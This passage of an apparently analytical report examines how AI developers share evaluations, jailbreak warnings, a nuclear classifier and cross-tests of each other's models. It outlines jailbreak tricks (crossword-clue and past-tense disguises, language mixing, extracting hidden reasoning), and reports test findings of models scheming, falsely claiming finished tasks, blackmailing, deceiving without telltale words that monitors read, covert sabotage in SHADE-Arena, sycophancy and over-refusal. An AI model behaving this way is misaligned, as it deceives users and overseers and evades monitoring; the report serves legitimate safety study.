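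A drawback of the tiers is that outsiders know the most about the least worrying models. Some of the experts wanted developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the model's overall level of risk, which is sensible for security.

Private test sets are in the most restrictive tier, although sharing them would save other developers money. But a footnote suggests that developers consider exchanging proprietary test sets through trusted networks such as the Forum.

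The experts also disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation techniques, the methods they use to improve a model's performance. Many were in favor, since other testers need the techniques to reproduce a result. Others worried that attackers would use them to get better performance from the same models. The Frontier Model Forum settled on a compromise in which developers might publish, for example, how many hours they spent on elicitation and share the details only with trusted contacts.

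### The same test in different hands

Two developers using the same questions can still get different scores, because their harnesses and elicitation vary. One remedy is for everyone to use the same testing software, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote Inspect for this purpose. AISI's *Open sourcing our testing framework Inspect* lists Inspect's main functions as writing prompts, giving models tools, running conversations with several turns and using models as graders. The OECD's catalogue entry, *Inspect*, names start-ups, academics, AI developers and governments among the intended users.

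The AI Security Institute has since added a playbook that describes how it evaluates frontier models. It spent two years building its testing system and wants to save others some of that work. A common harness such as Inspect removes many accidental differences, but testers still choose the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, so they can reach different scores with identical software. A fault in common software also affects all its users. Reflection AI found that a stray dollar sign caused Inspect to miss clear answers.

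Another remedy is for developers to use different methods but describe them fully. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives for different kinds of test.

Under STREAM, a report on the laboratory troubleshooting test would have to give the number of questions and show one with a sample answer. It would also have to describe the prompts and tools, how the grader worked, whether the model's safety restrictions were switched on, and how the developer recruited the technicians who set the human baseline. It would have to give the margin of error and the number of runs, and state in advance what result would prove its conclusion wrong. A rival could then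 at least tell whether its own score was comparable.

Some of these details may be too dangerous to publish. In that case, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The standard measures only how well a developer describes its tests, so a badly designed test with a thorough description would do well.

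*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports with the STREAM standard. The reports, published in spring 2025 before STREAM existed, covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed available. The three researchers were scoring the reports against a standard they had helped write, but in most cases two of them scored each test separately, and they invited the companies to object.

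Taken together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison and fully met eight of those, but no single report came close to that. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met only 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues think each company could easily improve by copying what the others already do well.

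None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They lacked a full account of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would overturn their conclusions. They also included no example questions, although the companies' own association, the FMF, had recommended publishing one, with any hazardous details removed, only weeks before the first of these reports. That recommendation was part of the FMF's reporting tiers, which were preliminary and voluntary.

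All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but their results are hard to compare. Only Google DeepMind gave margins of error, and it left out the human expert scores that the other two included. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used an early edition of the test with slightly different questions.

The form of the questions mattered even more. OpenAI's report used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its limit.

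### Sharing a method without the questions

A developer can avoid many of these problems by sharing advice on how to build a test while keeping the test private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) does this for tests in languages other than English. Safety training rarely covers other languages, and there is growing evidence that safeguards work less well in them. An attacker could therefore get around a model's refusal in English by translating the request. Most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 languages, and tests for weapons and cyberattacks are especially likely to be in English.

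The brief describes the main types of attack in general terms, such as mixing two languages in one request or spelling one language in another's script. It advises developers to choose languages by the risk they pose, and to test a small group thoroughly and others more lightly. It recommends using questions written by native speakers rather than translations from English, and checking automatic graders separately in each language. The last recommendation is based on an exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. The automatic graders often disagreed with human experts, most of all in Japanese and Telugu.

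The brief contains no test questions, and it explains why they would be even harder to share in several languages. If the English original has leaked, a translation of it is probably compromised too, and developers will find the leak harder to detect. Hazardous material can also leak through translators, translation software and annotation services. Export control laws may restrict who can read a question in another country. Each language also requires native speakers who understand weapons or cyberattacks, and such people are scarce. A photograph's hash is the same in every language, so sharing it requires no translation.

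A developer that follows the brief still has to find Japanese-speaking virologists and pay them to write questions. Another developer that follows the same advice will end up with a different test, so their scores won't be comparable. The Frontier Model Forum seems aware of this, because it calls for shared testing infrastructure with controlled access and names government safety institutes as natural partners. Such infrastructure would be much closer to GIFCT's database than another document on good practice would be.

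### Commercial reasons to keep a test private

Developers also have reasons for secrecy that are unrelated to attackers. Some appear in the companies' own documents, while others are inferences from how the business works.

| Possible reason | Documented or inferred? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tests take a lot of expensive expert time | Cost documented, motive inferred | OpenAI describes privately written tests as resource-intensive; the Frontier Model Forum stresses the shortage of experts |
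| A test set is company property | Documented | The Frontier Model Forum's tiers treat custom benchmarks as proprietary and restrict private test sets |
| Shared tests invite unfavourable comparisons | Inferred | Companies have made selective comparisons in tests of general ability |
| Tests reveal the direction of research | Inferred | A test shows which abilities a developer expects its models to have |

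Tests are expensive to write, which is the main argument for sharing them, so cost alone does not explain why developers keep them secret. A developer that has already paid for a test gains nothing by giving it away unless it gets something similar in return. Trading tests would solve this if each company believed the other's test was as good as its own, but neither can be sure of that without first reading the other's questions.

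The fear of unfavourable comparison is plausible but harder to prove. McCaslin and colleagues cite companies that compared their models with competitors' outdated scores, or tried several versions of a model to find one that did well on a particular test. These cases involved general ability, and the paper warns only that similar behaviour could spread to safety. MLCommons removed the models' names from the draft results of its jailbreak-resistance test and included only open-weight models. But it applies this policy to all benchmarks still in development and publishes named results for its established safety test, so its caution may have more to do with the test being unfinished than with sparing companies embarrassment.

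The argument that sharing tests reveals a company's research direction is weakest for biological weapons, because every large developer already says it tests for them. It is stronger for tests of whether a model can carry out AI research by itself, an ability that is dangerous in some circumstances but that developers badly want to build. A rival that saw the tasks in such a test could learn which parts of AI research the company hoped to automate next. Concern about competition law may also make companies more careful about what they exchange.

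An outside body that owns the test can remove several of these obstacles, but it would also make unfavourable comparisons between developers easier. It could tell each developer only its own score, which would make the test more attractive to companies but much less useful to everyone else.

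## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, 2025–2026

On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced that all six members had signed an agreement to tell one another about dangers they find in frontier AI models. It mostly covers warnings, such as news of a new way around a model's safeguards. A warning is easier to share than a test because it stays useful after a rival has read it.

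### What the companies agreed to share

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security. They include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who may be responsible, how they attack and what technical traces they leave.
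- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary, so a member that finds a serious flaw can keep it to itself. The FMF had spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and arrange legal protections. It had also piloted briefings on several jailbreaks that Anthropic published and on OpenAI's reports about hostile groups misusing its models, and helped notify researchers at the other companies. These were easy first trials because both companies had chosen to publish the material anyway.

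### The path of a warning

Suppose a researcher at one member company finds that its model refuses to explain how to break into a computer, but complies if the request is hidden in crossword clues. As a jailbreak, this trick counts as a vulnerability under the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes legal and technical arrangements for sharing such a discovery confidentially with the teams that build defences at other members.

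A second company could then try the crossword trick on its own model, add it to its safety tests and train the model on invented examples. These are among the nine uses the agreement permits, which also include threat detection, safety research and incident planning. Every use must serve safety or security, so the company could not use the trick to make its model better at crosswords.

The FMF has not explained whether a warning goes to all six members, whether FMF staff check it first, or whether recipients report back on what they did with it. The limits on use look hard to enforce, because companies cannot see each other's training data.

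### Sharing, reporting and responding

The FMF's brief distinguishes information sharing from two activities that people often confuse with it. The last row of the table applies this distinction to the crossword trick.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, in anticipation of harm | After a qualifying incident, within a set period | As soon as a company identifies an incident |
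| Who | Developers, researchers and governments inform one another | A company notifies an authority | The company's own teams act, sometimes with outside help |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Example | The finder warns other developers | A criminal uses the trick in a serious attack, and the company tells the authority | The company blocks the criminal's accounts and closes the gap |

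Incident reporting usually comes with legal duties and deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, companies that sign the European Union's AI Code of Practice must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement has no published deadlines, and the Forum stated in slides for a NIST workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

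The FMF wants to keep information sharing separate from mandatory incident reporting because companies would share less if joining a sharing scheme could trigger a duty to report. It recommends voluntary channels for near misses and other early warning signs that fall short of reportable incidents. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits the companies. A regulator would hear about an attack that used the crossword trick, but it might never learn that six companies had known about the trick for months.

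Governments may also receive some of this information directly from developers. Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told a US House committee that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels to the government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He asked for clear rules on when the public could obtain what companies disclose this way.

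### What members had exchanged by February 2026

The FMF gave its fullest account of the exchanges in February 2026, when *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A repository is more useful than a single warning because a developer can test each new model against the whole collection before release. In its May brief, the FMF added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but did not describe any.

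The FMF had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which are requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, someone who asks for a program that tries common passwords on a login page may be a security tester or a thief. Refusing every such request would avoid helping the thief but would also fail the tester. The resources include documents on good practice for a model's replies and datasets for evaluating those replies.

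These datasets are the clearest sign that the FMF's members have built tests together, since outside groups wrote the virology and bacterial tests. The FMF has not published how many prompts the datasets contain, how they are scored or which members use them.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) promised to share more about these resources later in 2026 and planned a trial of information sharing with frontier developers outside the FMF. In May it was still "working to expand" the scheme. By September it had listed neither a release of the datasets nor the start of a trial among its publications. This is only weak evidence that the datasets have not been shared, since the FMF had said that some of its resources were too sensitive to publish and could have shared them privately.

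The missing trial matters more because an attacker whom the six members have learned to stop can switch to another developer's model. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI, which is not a member, systematically shared information about incidents or model failures with other companies.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

In August 2025, Anthropic offered to share its way of detecting users who want help with nuclear weapons. It had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories.

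NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing a weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA had written the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it, and Anthropic used it to build the classifier.

Testing was awkward because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore generated artificial prompts from the NNSA's examples. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 such prompts. The NNSA checked the classifier's answers, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

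The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (0.038 ÷ 0.052). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Getting all 80 right is encouraging, but the true false alarm rate could still be nearly 4%.

That uncertainty matters because almost all real conversations are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate could produce far more false alarms than correct ones. The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's traffic. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

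Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the plan to share the approach through the FMF. Anthropic hoped the partnership would serve as a blueprint for other developers to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. It also said it was making "these resources" available, but did not say whether they included the list of signs or the classifier. If Anthropic shared only the blueprint, every other developer would need its own arrangement with the NNSA.

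The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published five months later, links to Anthropic's account as an example of a possible safeguard but does not name any other developer that has adopted the approach. The FMF's own workshops, held with a disarmament centre in Vienna, concentrated on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. Experts there had warned that weapons development would be hard to study without classified information. They also thought obtaining the material was a bigger obstacle for an attacker than learning how to use it.

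The FMF says its future work may include shared nuclear evaluations that need no secret information. Anthropic and the NNSA had already found one way to test a safeguard with artificial prompts, so other members could build on that method.

### Adversarial distillation

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses "adversarial" to describe distillation that covertly copies another company's model, often in breach of that company's terms of use.

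For example, a company could send a rival's chatbot thousands of difficult mathematics problems, record its answers and train its own model on them. The answers are more useful if they include the chatbot's step-by-step reasoning, which developers usually hide at least in part. The FMF explains that copiers try to recover the hidden reasoning indirectly, for instance by asking the model to correct someone else's reasoning or to grade an answer and explain the grade. A teacher marking homework might make the same requests, so the developer cannot easily tell who is copying. If developers compare the patterns they see, they may find a campaign that looked like ordinary use to each of them.

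The FMF argues that distillation is a safety problem because the student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their AI development, and that state-linked groups could then use the resulting models against the United States. If a developer openly releases a model made this way, criminals can use it too. He argued that efforts to secure American infrastructure would fail unless the government and industry also dealt with distillation.

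The companies also have a lot of money at stake. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three developers were sharing information through the FMF to detect copying. An anonymous source said US officials had estimated that unauthorised distillation cost American AI developers billions of dollars in annual profit. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. The developers had not yet shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation.

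The article does not say whether these exchanges fall under the March 2025 agreement. They could count as information about threats, since that category covers unauthorised access to a model. But the agreement allows members to use what they learn only for safety and security, and blocking those who copy a model also protects its developer's sales. According to the article's sources, uncertainty about competition law has limited the exchanges.

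Sharing information also has a technical limit. In September 2026, American developers were still warning the authorities about distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, writes that direct attacks are perhaps simple enough to stop, but that buying conversations from third parties is harder to prevent. If a copier buys conversations that ordinary users have already had with a chatbot, its own accounts may not look suspicious.

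### Do companies share more when their own business is at risk?

Some evidence suggests a commercial motive for sharing information about distillation. OpenAI has confirmed that it exchanges such information, whereas the public evidence on the nuclear classifier shows only that Anthropic made an offer. The accepted uses of distillation also point to a commercial motive. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described distillation as largely legitimate as long as researchers are not trying to build a model that competes with the original company's. If missing safeguards were the only concern, a model without them would be just as worrying when its makers had no plans to sell it.

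However, the companies wanted Washington's help against Chinese competitors, so they had a reason to publicise their work on distillation. They may exchange more information about jailbreaks than about distillation but publicise it less. Sharing jailbreaks is also a better test of their willingness to cooperate, because it shows competitors where a model is weak. The FMF says that its members have shared whole collections of jailbreaks, and Anthropic offered its nuclear method although no rival threatened its sales in that field.

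Pressure from governments can matter as much as pressure from competitors. Anthropic's programme for reporting CBRN jailbreaks is more restricted than its programme for cyber jailbreaks, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* attributes the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its launch because of its cyber abilities, so the company urgently needed to show that it could handle jailbreak reports. Security researchers' long tradition of disclosing software flaws may also explain part of the difference.

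The Fable 5 episode also led to a shared tool. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Its four measures closely match those in the rating framework the FMF released in late 2026, so the framework probably grew out of this work.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that an assessor scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each measure. The most important measure is how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic might score zero on this measure, because attackers can already buy that service on the black market. The FMF advises against relying on the scores while it collects comments.

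Members published a draft within months of a commercial crisis but kept their dual-use datasets private. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a scoring method helps an attacker much less than a set of dangerous questions does.

### The case for secrecy and its limits

The Future of Life Institute wrote in late 2025 that "details on implementation and use are unclear." The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) partly answered this in a February 2026 update that named the kinds of material members had exchanged. But by mid-2026, its *FMF Information Sharing* page listed only three public documents about the agreement. None gives the number of items shared, names the companies that received them or identifies the flaws that members fixed as a result. Readers therefore have only the FMF's word that sharing has improved safety.

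The FMF keeps shared information confidential because a published jailbreak could help attackers and details of a model's defences may be a company's intellectual property. It also argues that sharing depends on trust, which members would quickly lose if they feared that a disclosure would lead to a fine, a lawsuit or an advantage for a competitor.

These are good reasons to keep a particular jailbreak secret, but they apply less to totals. GIFCT publishes the number of hashes in its database without revealing the files behind them. Publishing totals is riskier for the FMF because it has only six members, and a report of two serious biological vulnerabilities would lead people to ask which companies had them. The FMF could reduce this risk by publishing totals a year late, similar to the delay it suggests for details of biological weaknesses.

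As with GIFCT's hashes, simply counting the shared jailbreaks would reward quantity. More useful measures would be how many also worked on the recipients' models and how long the recipients took to fix them.

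## Developers testing each other's models, 2025–2026

A developer can let a rival run tests on its model and benefit from the results without seeing the questions. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in June and early July 2025, and on 27 August each published what it had found in the other's models. Most of the tests concerned alignment, which means whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. They measured the models' behavior more than their knowledge, so the test material was less dangerous to handle than a set of virology questions.

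### The models and the access

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in mostly hidden text before they answer. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, usually with reasoning switched on. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

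All six models were already public, and the testers used them through the ordinary paid application programming interface (API), which lets outside software connect to a model. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters that run outside the model, since these would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, not ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can add instructions and filters.

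Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. It also left out OpenAI's flagship, o3-pro, because Anthropic's testing software did not work with the API that o3-pro required. The companies showed each other their results before publication to catch misunderstandings.

### What OpenAI found in Claude

OpenAI first tested whether the models followed the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should put its developer's instructions above a user's. In one test, the hidden instructions contained a password that the user tried to trick the model into revealing. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 when a user pressed the model over several messages to break its instructions. But OpenAI's testers had found these conversations by attacking OpenAI's own models and then replayed them word for word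 to Claude, so a weakness peculiar to Claude would not have shown up.

Claude did less well against jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for instance by translating it or adding distracting instructions. The Claude models were most vulnerable to a very simple disguise, putting the request in the past tense as if it were a question about history. This worked much more consistently on the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while o3 mostly resisted it.

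The score for this test counts only the most harmful tenth of a model's replies, as rated by an automatic grader, so it is very sensitive to the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model safely refuses all 100 attempts, but the grader wrongly gives five refusals the worst possible rating. An ordinary average would be 0.95, while the score based on the ten worst-rated replies would be 0.5.

OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from grading errors. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away tenants he disliked without breaking anti-discrimination law. The grader passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal but failed Opus 4 for telling him to judge everyone by the same lawful criteria, such as credit and rental history.

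The companies' models differed most on hallucination, the invention of false facts. OpenAI asked short factual questions and did not let the models search the web. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also hallucinated more.

On a second set of questions, which OpenAI had designed to be difficult for ChatGPT, the ratio of right to wrong answers was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Whether it is better to answer more questions or decline more then depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer. One answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right and 50 wrong, while the other answers 30 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong. They are equally useful if a wrong answer does as much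 harm as a right one does good, and the second is better if a wrong answer does more harm than that.

OpenAI also tested for scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people it is supposed to serve. It used 13 scenarios designed with Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, and ran each one 100 times per model. In one scenario, the model gets an impossible programming task and may falsely claim to have finished it. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini schemed more, so neither company's models were clearly better.

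OpenAI also counted the scenarios in which each model never or rarely schemed, because averages can hide large differences between models. A model that schemes every time in one scenario and never in the other 12 has the same average, 7.7%, as a model that schemes 7.7% of the time in all of them. OpenAI also noticed that when o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote so openly in its reasoning, whereas Opus 4 often avoided words connected with deception even as it deceived. This difference matters for anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

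### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied mainly on an AI auditor, a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. Starting from about 250 short prompts, the auditor posed as a user, invented a setting and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Another copy of Opus 4 scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, without being told which model was being tested. Staff read some of the transcripts and used Claude's summaries for the rest.

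GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often willing to help with clearly harmful requests if their instructions encouraged it, and a direct request was usually enough. In a milder example, GPT-4.1 advised a wealth manager on the savings of a 68-year-old widow who needed a steady income. It recommended putting 55% into shares, including leveraged funds and cryptocurrency, which would roughly triple the firm's fees. Opus 4 behaved in many of the same ways but resisted more, while Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

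Every model except o3 had problems with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage users who seemed to be delusional. They would first suggest that the user seek help, then begin encouraging the user after a few messages. o3 was also sycophantic at times, and in one conversation it accepted a simulated cancer patient's story of being poisoned by an oncologist and offered advice on collecting evidence. o3 refused harmless requests slightly more often than the other models, in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

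A second auditor, based on Sonnet 4, cast doubt on o3's advantage. It had no list of prompts and chose what to investigate. It examined each model 50 times, taking about half an hour each time. OpenAI's models were again somewhat easier to misuse, but o3 did no better than the Claude models. Two auditors from the same company ranked the same models differently, which is a good reason not to treat either ranking as settled.

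### What the companies could not control for

Both companies warned against precise comparisons because each knew its own models much better than its rival's. Anthropic's test software, which it had built for Claude, caused many of the problems. In most tests, the software wrote tool commands into the conversation as plain text instead of using OpenAI's mechanism for tool calls. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts, often by announcing a tool call and then not making it.

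These mistakes could make a rival's model look safer. SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, requires a model to complete an innocent task and a harmful one while another model monitors it for suspicious behavior. Claude succeeded at the harmful task considerably more often than OpenAI's models, and so appeared more dangerous. But Anthropic's software discarded the models' hidden reasoning between steps, which probably hurt the performance of o3 and o4-mini most. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how well the models could work under these conditions.

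The origin of a test also affects the comparison. OpenAI developed nearly all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. Anthropic had to modify the blackmail scenarios to use them on OpenAI's models. o3 then blackmailed someone in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic says these figures are not comparable with Claude's. A test written to expose faults in one company's models will probably miss some of the faults in another's, so a rival's clean report is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, though cross-testing should still find faults that the owner missed.

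Even trying to treat models equally can distort the results. OpenAI's models accept a message from the developer that takes priority over the user's, but OpenAI left it out of the comparison because Claude had no equivalent. In a test where the model had to tutor a pupil without giving away the answer, restoring that message raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75. The comparison therefore measured OpenAI's models in a weaker form than many customers could use.

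### What changed afterwards

Anthropic reported that its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, was significantly better at resisting misuse and moderately less sycophantic. It also changed the standing instructions it gives Claude to reduce sycophancy for many users. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved on sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to the exercise. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, only weeks after the tests, and said that most of the weaknesses Anthropic found matched problems it was already working on. Both companies were also describing their own products. The reports give better evidence that the exercise improved the tests. Anthropic learned that its tool format put other companies' models at a disadvantage, and OpenAI found many errors its grader had made in scoring Claude's replies.

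The timing was also a weakness, because OpenAI had a newer flagship by the time the results for its four models were published. Such testing would be more useful before a release, when the developer can still fix the problems its rival finds.

### The price of lending a model

When a developer lends its model to another company for testing, the tester doesn't have to hand over its test set, although the developer could still record the prompts, as with AILuminate. The tester collects thousands of the model's answers and could use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation. The two companies therefore need to agree on what each may store.

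The exercise also takes staff time. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run but wanted more shared software and standards, which it said could come from the American and British government testing institutes. Anthropic welcomed the precedent but expected such close coordination to remain a small part of its testing, because it takes a lot of organising and often requires knowledge of unfamiliar models.

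Competitors can distrust each other even over ordinary commercial access to models. In August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it planned to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had bought, because it was not confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the companies later reached a new agreement, with stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models and their outputs. A contract can evidently overcome a good deal of distrust, but OpenAI also had a customer to keep, whereas a safety test brings in no revenue.

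### Tools that anyone can use

Anthropic thought it could reach more developers by publishing its tests. By August 2025 it was already releasing SHADE-Arena, its blackmail scenarios and an auditing agent, and it later released Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models through simulated conversations. OpenAI had based its own jailbreak test on StrongREJECT, a benchmark from a research paper.

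A rival developer can use an open tool without signing a contract or disclosing the results. This makes the tool easy to adopt, but outsiders learn who uses it only if developers report it. Open tests can also leak into training data. An auditor that generates new conversations is less exposed to this than a fixed list of questions, though a developer could still train its model on the auditor's starting prompts.

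Researchers can also test a rival's public models without the company's cooperation. In 2025, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme and researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on these scenarios and found that the models responded very differently in many cases. A formal agreement has to offer more than public access, such as relaxed filters, help from people who know the model, or access before release.

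### The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed in 2026

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that, earlier that year, the two companies and their lawyers had discussed a more formal arrangement, a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for weaknesses. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data. These terms come from a single unnamed source, whose account Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 relayed in *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*.

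The original report did not establish whether the companies had signed a deal, and neither would comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as still under way. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the companies had reached the contract stage but abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence because the article, written for investors, relayed another outlet's summary. Neither company has announced an agreement or published a second round of results.

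The promise not to keep data would have dealt with part of the distillation problem, but it could also have made the tests less useful. Graders make mistakes, and OpenAI discovered how many only because its staff went back and read Claude's replies. A tester that had to delete the replies quickly would find it harder to check a surprising result or defend it if the other company objected.

Ehsan suggests that lawyers may have been the obstacle. A company that shows a rival where its model fails suffers for it immediately, while everyone shares the safety benefit. If it then releases the model despite a written warning, the warning could be used against it in court. Ehsan concludes that such testing almost certainly cannot remain voluntary, because a company that stays out avoids creating this evidence. The 2025 exercise is an imperfect counterexample, since both companies tested public models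 and neither could delay the other's next release.

### Musk's proposal

In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, proposed that AI developers give rivals a week or two of early access to test their models before release (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The government would step in only if a company failed to act on a problem that others had found. This would go further than the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, whose members do not give each other unreleased models.

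Musk repeated the idea at a conference in September. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he wanted to include xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four of the leading Chinese companies. He argued that companies should not assess their own models, and acknowledged that his rivals had not agreed. Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) explains that each company would run its own tests through an API and could warn the public about any fault the developer had not fixed. Musk thought the risk of civil or criminal claims would make developers take such warnings seriously, but Ehsan thinks the same risk gives them a reason not to take part.

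A week or two is enough for automated tests. Anthropic's second auditor took only half an hour for each investigation, and a developer can run many at once. Checking the results takes longer. If OpenAI had published its first jailbreak scores as a warning about Claude, it would have accused a competitor based largely on its own grader's errors. Any scheme with public warnings would need to give the accused company time to reply and have a third party settle disagreements.

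Musk's scheme would also let each company learn how good its competitors' new models were before launch and change its own plans in response. The 2025 exercise avoided this by using models already on sale.

### Independent testers and shared contractors

OpenAI has since given its deepest access to organisations that do not compete with it. In November 2026, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, their staff can talk to the people who built a model and see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of the model, which is more than most companies would show a rival. OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under an accord that it and other technology companies had signed at the White House.

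| Arrangement | Models | Access for the tester | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise, 2025 | Released | API with some filters relaxed | Both published results |
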